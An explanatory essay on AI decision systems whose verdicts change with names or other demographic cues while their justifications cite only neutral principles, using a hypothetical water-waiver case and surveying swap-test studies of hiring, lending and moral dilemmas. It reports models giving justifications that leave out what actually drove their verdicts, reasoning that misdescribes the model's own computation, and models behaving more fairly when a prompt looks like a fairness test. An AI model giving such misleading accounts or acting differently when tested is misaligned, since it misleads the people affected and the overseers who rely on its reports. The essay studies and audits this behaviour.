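# When AI verdicts change with demographics but their justifications cite only neutral principles: explanation, pretext or untested claim

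## When a verdict changes with a name and its justification does not

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a case file and an instruction to decide, it can return a verdict, such as grant or refuse, and a justification, which is the text it gives to support the verdict. The justification often appeals to a neutral principle, meaning a ground for deciding that does not mention group membership, such as need, merit or keeping promises.

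Auditors can check such a system with a swap test. They run the same case twice, changing only a demographic cue (a name, a pronoun, an affiliation, an explicit label), and compare the verdicts. Sometimes the verdict changes while both justifications cite only the neutral principle. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists differ on what such a justification is then worth to the person turned down or to a court reviewing the decision.

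### The hardship waiver

In this hypothetical case, a city uses a language model to judge which residents deserve a hardship waiver, which cancels overdue water charges for people who cannot afford them. For each application, the model returns a verdict and a short justification. An official signs the decision letters, which all cite need and fairness.

An auditor runs each of 1,000 applications twice, once with name A and once with name B, and changes nothing else. People associate the two names with different ethnic groups.

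| | Granted with name B | Refused with name B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted with name A | 600 | 55 | 655 |
| Refused with name A | 25 | 320 | 345 |
| Total | 625 | 375 | 1,000 |

The two verdicts agree in 920 pairs. The other 80 are flipped pairs, which statisticians call discordant pairs. Only name A gets the waiver in 55 of them, and only name B does in the other 25. The grant rates are 65.5 per cent for A and 62.5 per cent for B. Someone who compared only those rates would see a 3-point gap and miss that 8 per cent of the applications received opposite verdicts. A statistical test is needed to assess whether chance could produce a split of 55 to 25, and the table alone does not show that any one resident was denied the waiver because of her name.

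One of the 55 pairs concerns a resident with two children whose employer cut her hours in March. She owes $640 and has $900 in savings. With name A on the file, the model's output was:

> Granted. The household has lost income, and its $900 in savings will go on rent and food. Waivers exist for residents in need, and fairness to other ratepayers means keeping them for such residents.

With name B, it was:

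> The waiver is refused. The household has $900 in savings, more than the $640 it owes. Waivers exist for residents in need, and fairness to other ratepayers means keeping them for those residents.

An official who saw only one of the letters would find a relevant fact and a lawful principle in it, and would probably sign it. The problem appears when the two are compared, because the savings and the principle are the same and only the name differs.

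Real pairs can look like this. In a loan experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed the verdict of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one response and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, and it cited religion in neither.

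### Why the letter is not a record of the computation

The letter may not record how the model reached its verdict. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the network runs one pass of computation over all the text so far, including the application with the name in it. It produces the word "Refused" in one or a few passes, and the sentence about savings in further passes.

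If the system writes the justification after the verdict, it is continuing a text that already contains "Refused", so it is likely to argue for refusing. If it writes the reasoning first, as in chain of thought, the verdict can depend on that reasoning. But the name is still in the input at every step, and it can affect both which facts the reasoning stresses and the verdict directly. The system does not copy the causes of the verdict into the letter in either case, so the letter needs explaining as much as the verdict does.

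Training does not necessarily close this gap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a chain of thought is evaluated by its answer, and that this objective does not require the model to describe itself accurately.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, while it added 36 and 59. They found components that worked like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") alongside components that calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup. Its reply is a perfectly good defence of the answer 95 but a seriously incomplete account of how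 the model reached it.

Barez and colleagues say part of the cause is that these networks run many pathways in parallel, while a paragraph can describe only one at a time. They concede that the evidence on internal mechanisms comes mainly from smaller models.

A justification is faithful when it names the factors that produced the verdict, though it need not describe every internal step. Barez and colleagues ask for the causally important factors and a correct description of how they fit together. If the name was one of those factors in the waiver case, a letter that mentions only need and savings is unfaithful, even if its figures are accurate. The name is then an unstated influence, a factor that systematically changes verdicts but that no justification cites as a reason.

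The gap between a model's written reasoning and its computation is not always wide. On hard problems, a model may need its written steps to reach the answer, which makes them part of the computation. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this, but add that reasoning can be necessary to a task and still omit some information the model used. There is also evidence that training can improve models' descriptions of themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe their own internals, including how particular input tokens influenced the output, and used existing interpretability tools to supply the correct answers. The researchers call the trained models' generalization to new queries non-trivial. A model with such training might report that a name had mattered. Without that training or a separate check, the absence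 of the name from a letter is weak evidence that the name had no effect.

A model's reasoning before a verdict and its justification afterwards can also rely on different arguments. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and compared the type of argument in the reasoning, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, with the type in the later justification. The types differed on at least 20 per cent of the dilemmas for every model whose reasoning they could score. A single judge model did all the classifying, and for two of the models it had only a summary of the reasoning, so some of the mismatch may be measurement error. Even so, a resident who receives only the final letter cannot assume that it repeats the argument in the reasoning.

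### Explanation and justification

The addition example shows the difference between two things that everyday English calls "the reason" for a verdict. An explanation gives the reason that produced the verdict, while a justification gives a reason that would support it. The two can be the same, and ideally they are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a similar distinction for human action, between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The obesity argument is no worse when she makes it, but it is not why she acted. The entry also describes reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having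 motivated anyone. This third category is useful for software because we can say that a name explains a refusal without first settling whether a language model acts for reasons.

In computer science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) draws much the same boundary. It defines a justification as telling people why a decision is good, which need not involve describing the process that led to it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, instead treats an explanation as one part of a justification. It also adopts the legal scholar Schauer's point that giving a reason for a decision typically means invoking a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. The reason in the letter to A, "Waivers exist for residents in need", covers everyone in the same circumstances, so if the city means it, the city has committed itself to treating B the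 same way.

Each letter cites a fact that is relevant to need. Lost income favours a waiver, and savings larger than the debt count against one. In a close case, two conscientious officials might weigh these facts differently, and each could defend the result by appealing to need and fairness. But that principle cannot justify the difference between the verdicts, since the two files are equal in need.

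An explanation would have to account for that difference. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) proposes that an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the output. It lists questions people want answered, including whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision and why two similar-looking cases were decided differently. A resident could ask the city both questions about her name, and neither letter would help the city answer them.

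### Who answers for the letter, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) narrowly defines accountability, a term used loosely in politics, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The article concerned European governance, but much later writing on algorithms builds on it.

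The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, including informal ones such as damaging publicity, though nobody has to impose them. He also argues that transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. A city that put every waiver letter online but gave nobody the standing to question them would be transparent but not accountable.

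The refused resident has a good claim to ask the questions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that a person harmed by blameworthy action almost always belongs to the forum and may demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) separates the public from both the actors who develop or operate a system and the regulators who serve as forums, and says that courts often arbitrate disputes over harm.

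The actor is harder to identify when a model writes the reasons, because Bovens's actor is an individual or an organisation and a language model is neither. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, propose treating the AI system as a "proxy actor" whose generated rationales serve as the account that auditors examine. They present this as a method for audits and say it does not imply that the system has legal personhood or moral culpability. Someone else must therefore carry the obligation and face the consequences. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) names developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as possible actors. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, includes in its definition of accountability the ability to identify responsible actors throughout a system's lifecycle.

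Three parties could be held to account for the waiver: the developer that built the model, the city as deployer (the organisation that uses the system to make or advise on decisions), and the official who signed the letter. Bovens calls this difficulty the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a body, its head on behalf of everyone, any member for the whole, or each individual for his or her own contribution. Legal and administrative forums often choose the organisation, which spares them the work of establishing who did what.

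That choice suits the waiver case. The city has the power to grant or refuse the waiver, and by sending the letter it adopts the model's text as its own account. The official is responsible for her own part, which may be small if she signs a hundred letters a day and never sees a matched pair of cases. The developer is responsible for different conduct, such as how it trained and tested the model.

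Bovens wrote about ministers and civil servants, and did not discuss officials who sign letters written by a model. An official who made a decision herself can at least try to report why she made it. An official who signs a model's letter can defend the verdict, but she has no first-hand knowledge of what produced it, and she can't learn it from the letter. If a court asks why B was refused, the city can justify the refusal immediately, but it will need to run tests to explain what caused it.

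### Three answers

On one view, the stated principle is enough for accountability, whatever happened inside the model. The city has publicly given a reason that the resident can contest and that a court can hold the city to in later cases.

Another view treats the stated principle as pretext, which in anti-discrimination law means a lawful reason given in place of the true one. If the name changed the verdict, the city gave the resident a false account when it cited need, and a forum should hold that against the city.

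Others would treat the principle as a claim about how the system behaves, and would not accept it until it passed counterfactual tests. These tests change one feature of a case to see whether the verdict responds as the justification implies. The city would have to show that its verdicts change when need changes, but not when only the name does, before anyone relied on its letters.

These answers compete only where the cited principle does not make the demographic detail relevant. Suppose the auditor had added the words "uses a wheelchair" instead of changing the name. Disability can bring extra costs, which affect need, so the changed verdict might follow from the principle. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and they hold that whether a factor is inappropriate depends on the context. One factor their method flagged in hiring was Spanish language ability,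 which some jobs require. The name on a waiver application, however, is irrelevant to both need and fairness as the city describes them in its letters.

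## What demographic swap experiments have found

A swap experiment can count the pairs in which changing the demographic cue changes the verdict, and it can check whether the justifications in those pairs mention the cue. An experiment that only counts verdicts may reveal unequal treatment, but it can't show whether the stated reasons left out the cause.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether irrelevant features in a prompt changed the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and whether the models' written reasoning mentioned those features. In one test, they ordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models' answers shifted towards the planted features, and their reasoning defended the new answers without mentioning the features. On questions about social stereotypes, the models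 gave stereotyped answers and justified them on other grounds. These models are several generations old, and most of the planted features had nothing to do with demographics. Later experiments on hiring and lending still use the same method of changing something that should not matter and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Hiring, loans and admissions

The most detailed results come from Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan experiment supplied the two conflicting responses described earlier. They asked seven models from 2025 to decide whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. The hiring files paired professional résumés with a job description. The loan and university applications were synthetic, built from public datasets.

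Rather than choosing the cues in advance, the researchers had a separate language model propose them. It read 30 sample files per task and listed attributes that might sway a decision, such as gender or the formality of the writing. For each attribute, a model created two versions of every file, one that made the attribute prominent and one that removed or reversed it. The model under test gave a verdict on both versions and wrote out its reasoning each time. An attribute counted as an unstated influence if it moved verdicts in one direction more than chance would explain and if, in pairs where the verdict changed, no more than 30 per cent of responses cited it as a reason for the decision.

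In the loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 applications and approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants with a majority religion. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in a million experiments. The responses cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where swapping the religion changed the decision.

The 3.7 points amount to roughly 90 more flips towards the minority applicant than away from her. The total number of flipped pairs can be much larger, as in the waiver table.

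For each task, the next table shows how many of the seven models had an unstated influence of gender, or of race and ethnicity, and the range of effect sizes in percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group.

| Task | Files | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 |
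| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 |

Three models favoured loan applicants whose English seemed proficient, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured applicants who wrote formally. Either preference could work against immigrants or people with little schooling, but an auditor who tested only names and pronouns would have missed both.

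The finding that responses did not cite the attribute relies on the judgement of another language model, which agreed with human labels on 84 per cent of a sample of 100. Its errors were mostly reports of a citation where the humans saw none, which would lead it to undercount responses that left the attribute out. The researchers also tested their method by planting biases in one model through hidden instructions. The method caught 85 per cent of the biases that the model was told to keep out of its reasoning, and it never flagged one that the model stated openly. However, the judge can miss a response that cites a stand-in for the group, such as an activity that people associate with it.

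The individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern. About a third of them have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero. An edit meant to change one attribute can also introduce others. A quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed attributes, but some odd files remained, including one in which an applicant called Miguel Garcia had a Hindu affiliation. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that such side effects could influence the apparent direction of a bias. They think side effects are unlikely to explain everything, because the same directions recur across thousands of files and models from several developers.

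They also reran the set-ups of four earlier bias studies. GPT-3.5-turbo showed six significant effects in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, showed no significant demographic effects, although the earlier study had found some on other tasks.

Models also differ in how often they mention demographic attributes. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related attribute in 6 per cent of its responses to the unedited files, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5 per cent. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in her favour. In loan decisions, it noted the background and called it irrelevant to the finances. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a disclaimer as a mention, so a model that called a name irrelevant could avoid the label "unstated" even if its verdicts changed with the name. That false disclaimer would mislead an applicant more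 than a letter that did not mention her name.

### Hiring prompts that resemble real ones

The résumés in the hiring task came from an earlier experiment in Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real information technology résumés, gave them names that signalled a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt warned the model against discrimination, in one of four wordings.

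With a short, generic prompt, the warnings appeared to work, and racial gaps in interview rates were around 2 points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for one open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

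The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men in every model and setting where they appeared. They stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed from the prompt all the phrases from Meta's careers page that praised diversity, which might have explained the pattern.

In the conditions with a significant gap, they also searched the models' reasoning for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any mention of either. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. The verdict flipped on 63 résumés, and none of the reasoning for these acknowledged a demographic factor.

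The experiment also offers some evidence about the cause. Karvonen and Marks recorded the internal activity of four open-weight models as they read texts about people of different races and genders, and measured how it differed between groups. They then adjusted this activity to the midpoint between groups while the models judged résumés, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually to below 1. The adjustment also worked on résumés without names, where the only cue was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black university or a mostly White one. Although a university's name can also suggest prestige or region, the adjustment came from unrelated texts about race and gender, so its success suggests that the models were inferring race and using it.

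The prompts were still simpler than a real hiring process. They had no detailed job description, and the résumés covered one industry and two racial groups. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller effects on the same résumés, about 3 to 5 points, and think this is because their models always reasoned before deciding.

### Small ethnic differences and a large effect of order

Other audits find almost no difference by ethnicity. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report from the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 kinds of decision. Half were favourable to the person chosen, such as a mortgage or an organ transplant, and half were unfavourable, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each model saw every pair of files twice, with the demographic labels swapped the second time.

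Most models showed no significant ethnic difference in the favourable decisions. When Rozado pooled all the models, they chose White candidates slightly less often (an association of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). This difference disappeared when he deleted the line stating each person's ethnicity and left only the names. No model showed a significant ethnic difference in the unfavourable decisions.

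Gender mattered more. The models chose women in 56.4 per cent of the favourable decisions, though the gap was not significant in the two medical decisions. In the unfavourable decisions they chose men only 51.3 per cent of the time. The only unfavourable scenario with a significant difference was a relationship dispute, in which the models were more likely to blame the man.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, tested 22 models across 70 professions. The models picked the candidate with a woman's name in 56.9 per cent of about 30,700 choices between two CVs. The preference disappeared when neutral labels replaced the names and men and women were equally likely to get each label.

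The order of candidates in the prompt had a larger effect than their gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 per cent of the time, about twice as far from an even split as the gender result, and 21 of the 22 models showed this bias. In the think-tank report, the first candidate received 57.2 per cent of the favourable decisions. Being listed first is not evidence of merit, so a justification that credits the winner's qualifications can omit a cause of the decision even when demographics had no influence.

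Rozado also had the models rate each CV separately on a scale from 1 to 10. Women scored higher on average by a negligible amount, and no single model showed a significant difference. This result is relevant to the hardship waiver, where the model also considers one application at a time. It seems to conflict with the other hiring experiments, which found gaps when models judged one file at a time.

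Differences between the experiments could explain this. A yes-or-no decision has a threshold, so a shift too small to notice in an average rating can still turn a close refusal into an acceptance. Karvonen and Marks also found that gaps appeared only with certain combinations of company details, selection rules and answer formats. A near-null result and a 12-point gap are each good evidence about the set-up that produced them.

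### Moral verdicts

Hiring models can cite skills and experience, but in a moral dilemma a model has to rely more directly on a principle such as fairness or keeping promises. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options. Human annotators had marked which option was better for the person described.

Each model first decided the dilemma with no demographic information. It then decided again with the person's gender and race or religion stated as a label, and again when it had to work out the same facts from a logic puzzle. Typical clues were "A and B have the same gender" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian." The researchers counted a verdict as going against the person if the model first chose the option that helped the person and then switched.

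On the hardest puzzles, verdicts against the person were 4.4 percentage points more common than with labels, while switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. These are averages over 13 of the 14 models, because the other rarely gave a usable answer. All 13 identified the people in the puzzles correctly at least 91 per cent of the time, so mistaken identity does not explain the change. Shafiei and colleagues call the pattern performative compliance, meaning that a model behaves more fairly when the prompt looks like a fairness test.

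Verdicts became less favourable to every group the researchers tested, including men and White people, and the 4.4 points do not measure a gap between groups. A group's net score is the switches in a person's favour minus the switches against them. For women it fell from +2.8 with labels to −0.9 with puzzles, for non-binary people from +3.1 to −0.5, and for men from +0.5 to −2.7. The gap between the best- and worst-treated genders therefore shrank slightly. Among the racial and religious groups it grew from 4.0 to 5.4 points, mostly because the score for Hispanic people fell from −0.1 to −5.1.

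Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 235B) instead became more favourable overall when they had to infer the person's identity. The change was most consistent for women, whose score fell in 11 of the 13 models. That result is significant by itself (p = 0.022) but would not be after a standard correction for testing eight groups.

The effort of solving a puzzle could also affect a verdict, whatever the puzzle is about, so Shafiei and colleagues tested puzzles with no demographic content. The extra work explained most of the change in the smaller open-weight models, but the missing label seemed to be responsible in the leading commercial models. In most models, verdicts also shifted in the same direction when names replaced the puzzles, which is closer to the waiver case.

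Audits that state a person's group explicitly may therefore miss some of the effect of demographics, but stating the group can also increase the measured effect. In Rozado's hiring study, adding a line that stated each candidate's gender increased the preference for women from 56.9 to 58.9 per cent.

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) changed only gender or grammar. They started with 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and wrote 26 variants of each, with different pronouns, names and gender labels. They then asked nine models to classify all 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair. The models tended to favour non-binary subjects and disfavour men.

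Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine models, was 19.6 per cent more likely to call a sentence fair when its subject was a single non-binary person, referred to in the third person. It was 22.9 per cent more likely to call a sentence unfair when the sentence addressed a group of men as "you". These were the largest differences, but they combine gender with grammar. Sentences addressed to "you" were generally judged fair less often, so gender alone accounts for only part of the differences. Some variants were also awkwardly worded ("They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise"), which may have affected the result.

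A model that applied a principle of desert consistently would not show the grammatical effect, because whether someone deserves a raise for working hard does not depend on whether the sentence says "you" or "she".

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They put each version of the question to each model 50 times, and the models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers of eight models.

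| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
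| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Wherever the table shows a significant gender gap, the model judged violence against a man more acceptable. GPT-5.5 nearly always rejected abusing a woman and usually accepted abusing a man for the same purpose. Three models gave the same answer regardless of gender. Llama 4 Scout and Copilot rejected all the violence and DeepSeek accepted all of it, so treating men and women alike doesn't show that a verdict is good.

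These gaps are far larger than those in the hiring experiments, but they come from a single extreme scenario. Asking the same question 50 times shows how stable a model's answer is, but researchers would need to test many different dilemmas to learn how it judges other cases.

### Reasoning before the verdict

If demographic cues mostly affect quick judgments, making a model reason first might remove their influence. Madur (2026) tested this in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* by running five models with reasoning mode on and with it off or at its lowest setting. Thirty of the 100 moral scenarios formed ten triplets, each with three versions of the same situation that differed in a demographic detail. A triplet counted as inconsistent if one version received a different verdict from the others.

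Reasoning reduced inconsistency in three models and did not increase it in any. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from three inconsistent triplets to one, GPT-5.5 went from two to one, and Qwen3.5 also improved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each had one inconsistent triplet with and without reasoning.

The test used only ten triplets, so GPT-5.5's improvement amounts to a single case. Madur also gave the models ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording, and no model changed its verdict on more than one pair. One inconsistent triplet is thus not much more than rewording alone might produce. Some of the triplets varied criminal history or occupation, which a principle could make relevant. The measure also does not record which group received the harsher verdict. The models reasoned at very different lengths, from an average of 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

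The hiring experiments are less encouraging. Karvonen and Marks found that asking for reasoning removed the racial gaps that Meta's details had produced in the three commercial models. The gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. That test used an older Claude model in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Rozado found no link between a model's use of extra reasoning and its preference for women. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, with a related model without that training. The two had the same number of unstated influences on their loan decisions, but the influences differed.

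Reasoning can reduce the effect of a demographic cue in some settings, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably. A deployer therefore cannot assume that names had no effect on a model's verdicts just because the model reasoned first.

### Which experiments examined the justifications

Only Turpin and colleagues, Arcuschin and colleagues, and Karvonen and Marks measured both whether the verdict changed and whether the justification left out the demographic detail. The two later teams studied decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They also examined reasoning produced before the verdict, whereas a resident would receive a letter written for her. Henselmans and colleagues found that these two kinds of text often rely on different arguments, so letters might mention names more or less often than the reasoning does.

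None of the moral-judgment experiments reported justifications along with verdicts. Fernandes and colleagues told their models to answer only 0 or 1, Bolzoni and Capraro accepted only a number from 1 to 7, and Shafiei and colleagues scored a choice between two options. These studies show that a demographic cue can change moral verdicts, but not whether models would leave that cue out of their justifications.

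Madur came closest, with a prompt that asked for a verdict, two or three sentences of reasoning and a one-sentence statement of the principle applied, but the demographic comparison used only the verdicts. Madur has released all 2,963 responses, so another researcher could check whether the principles stated in the inconsistent triplets mention the detail that changed. Rozado's hiring study has similar unused material, because the models explained their choices at length and the analysis extracted only the name of the chosen candidate.

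Madur's data include one result about the stated grounds, because each model also had to label its ethical framework, for example as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules). Turning on reasoning changed Claude's verdict in 1 per cent of scenarios and its label in 9 per cent. For DeepSeek the figures were 8 and 19 per cent, and in all five models the label changed more often than the verdict. So in some scenarios a model kept the same verdict but declared a different framework.

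An older study, Mao and Zhao's *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), compared models' statements with their choices. It had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers and choose between two applicants in 10,000 randomly generated pairs. The profiles varied in nine attributes, including gender, education and job plans, and the models answered in one word. The two applicants usually differed in many ways, so this was not a swap test, but the random variation let the researchers estimate each attribute's average effect.

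In separate interviews, Mao and Zhao asked the models how they made such decisions. GPT-3.5 replied that "gender should not influence immigration decisions" and that choosing on that basis would be discrimination. Yet both models preferred women. Mao and Zhao call the preference slight, and gender mattered far less than job plans. But their estimates imply that, between a man and a woman with otherwise identical profiles, GPT-3.5 would choose the woman about 58% of the time and GPT-4 about 63%, compared with about 53% for the people who took the original survey.

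The interviews show that a model's general statement of principle can be a poor guide to its decisions, though the mismatch did not always hide a bias. GPT-4's interview answer was that applicants from countries such as Iraq and Sudan might need additional security checks, but in its choices it was slightly more likely to admit applicants from those two countries than otherwise similar applicants from India. The interviews do not show that either model gave a false reason for a particular choice, because the choices came without reasons.

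## The view that stated principles are enough for accountability

A person could accept all of these findings and still think that the city's letters are enough for accountability, for either of two reasons. The explanatory reason is that need settles most waiver applications, so a letter that cites need is usually right about why the resident won or lost. The justificatory reason is that the city owes the resident a decision it can show to be defensible under public rules, but not a description of how it reached that decision.

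Evidence about models could refute the explanatory version. The justificatory version depends more on what accountability is for, so the dispute over it is mostly legal and philosophical.

### Need as the usual cause

In the waiver table, 920 of the 1,000 applications received the same verdict under either name. According to the explanatory version, the name changes the verdict in a few close cases, and the household's circumstances decide the rest.

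The level of agreement between the two runs supports this. If the runs had been unrelated, with the model granting 65.5 per cent of applications under one name and 62.5 per cent under the other regardless of what was in the file, they would have agreed in about 539 of the 1,000 pairs (0.655 × 0.625 + 0.345 × 0.375 = 0.539). They agreed in 920, so most of the verdicts depend on something that stays the same in both runs.

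The table can't show that this something is need. The model could be responding to the length of the application or, like some of the loan models, to the fluency of its English, neither of which changes with the name. A model that refused everyone would give the same verdict within all 1,000 pairs. The closest evidence that relevant factors dominate is the weight Mao and Zhao's older models gave to job plans.

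The explanatory version can also reasonably be defended in the close cases. Suppose the model would have granted the waiver under both names if the resident had $90 in savings instead of $900. Her savings and the name were then both causes of the refusal under name B. The refusal letter cites only one of them, which makes it incomplete but not false. People often give incomplete reasons. A bank that refuses a loan because of low income might not mention that it had also nearly used up its lending budget. The comparison is limited, however, because the bank is allowed to consider its budget, while no rule lets the city consider a name.

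Henselmans and colleagues found a mismatch between reasoning and justification. On average, the two texts used the same type of argument in about 72 per cent of dilemmas. But one type, which recommends an action because it promotes some value, was so common in both texts that random pairing would produce a match about half the time. The texts therefore matched more often than chance, but only modestly so. Two texts can also use the same type of argument while both omit the name.

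### Why causal history might not matter

The justificatory version of this view does not depend on the name having only a small effect on the verdict. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, argues that computer scientists have mostly built explanations for the wrong people. Her early example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It could explain its recommendations, so that a doctor could reject any based on faulty reasoning. Someone refused a loan, by contrast, wants to know whether the decision was fair and followed the rules.

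Hadfield's example of a valid justification is "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you." Invalid ones include a policy of not lending to people of a certain race, a bribe to the loan officer, and the use of a random number generator. She then imagines an MRI scan of the loan officer during the decision, which might show that a certain brain region helped cause the refusal. That causal claim would be true, but it would be neither a good nor a bad reason for refusing the loan. She concludes that people affected by automated decisions need "justifiable AI" more than explainable AI.

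Gillis and Simons reach a similar conclusion about European data protection law, arguing that the form of explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises the problem that the explanations people have reason to want are hard, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. If so, perhaps no city could meet a duty to supply them. That doesn't show that residents can do without them, since a city that can't explain a system could decide not to use it.

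An official can check the reasons stated in the waiver letters without knowing what caused the model's verdicts. The refusal letter gives savings of $900 and a debt of $640. The official can compare these figures with the bank statement and the bill, and can look up whether the city's rules allow savings to count. If the household had only $500 in savings, the letter's justification would fail.

Publishing a reason also commits the city to applying it in later cases. If savings larger than the debt justify a refusal today, they also justify one next month. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) describes how courts build up law in this way, with each resolved dispute making the rules more complete for later ones. But a more specific letter commits the city to more. "Waivers exist for residents in need" is compatible with almost any pattern of grants and refusals.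 The sentence about savings exceeding the debt rules out much more, including the waiver that the model granted to the same household under name A.

The letter also gives the resident reasons she can contest. She can attach her lease and reply that the $900 will go toward rent. A printout of the network's activity would give her nothing to respond to. But she can contest only the reasons she is given. If her name changed the verdict, she might win her appeal on the rent without anyone learning that it had.

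A principle also needs to be justifiable to people who disagree with it. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that asking AI systems simply to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, does not take seriously the need to justify how they operate to the people they affect, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable. They propose aligning systems with principles that result from fair processes. If the city had adopted its waiver rule after fair public hearings, for example, it could defend the rule even to a ratepayer who wanted a stricter one.

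This argument is about which principles a system should follow. It supports the city's reliance on need but does not show whether the model applied that principle to a particular resident. In an earlier essay, *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) treats public justification as one of several requirements of justice, alongside support for citizens' rights and fair outcomes, so a system with an excellent public rationale could still fail the others.

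### The comparison with judges

An appeal court reviews a judgment by reading the judge's opinion and asking whether the evidence supports the facts she found, whether she stated the law correctly, and whether her result follows from the two. It does not ordinarily ask whether she disliked the defendant's accent or was tired. Later judges can follow the opinion without knowing her state of mind. Proponents of this view argue that if this is enough to hold judges accountable, it should be enough for a city that uses a language model.

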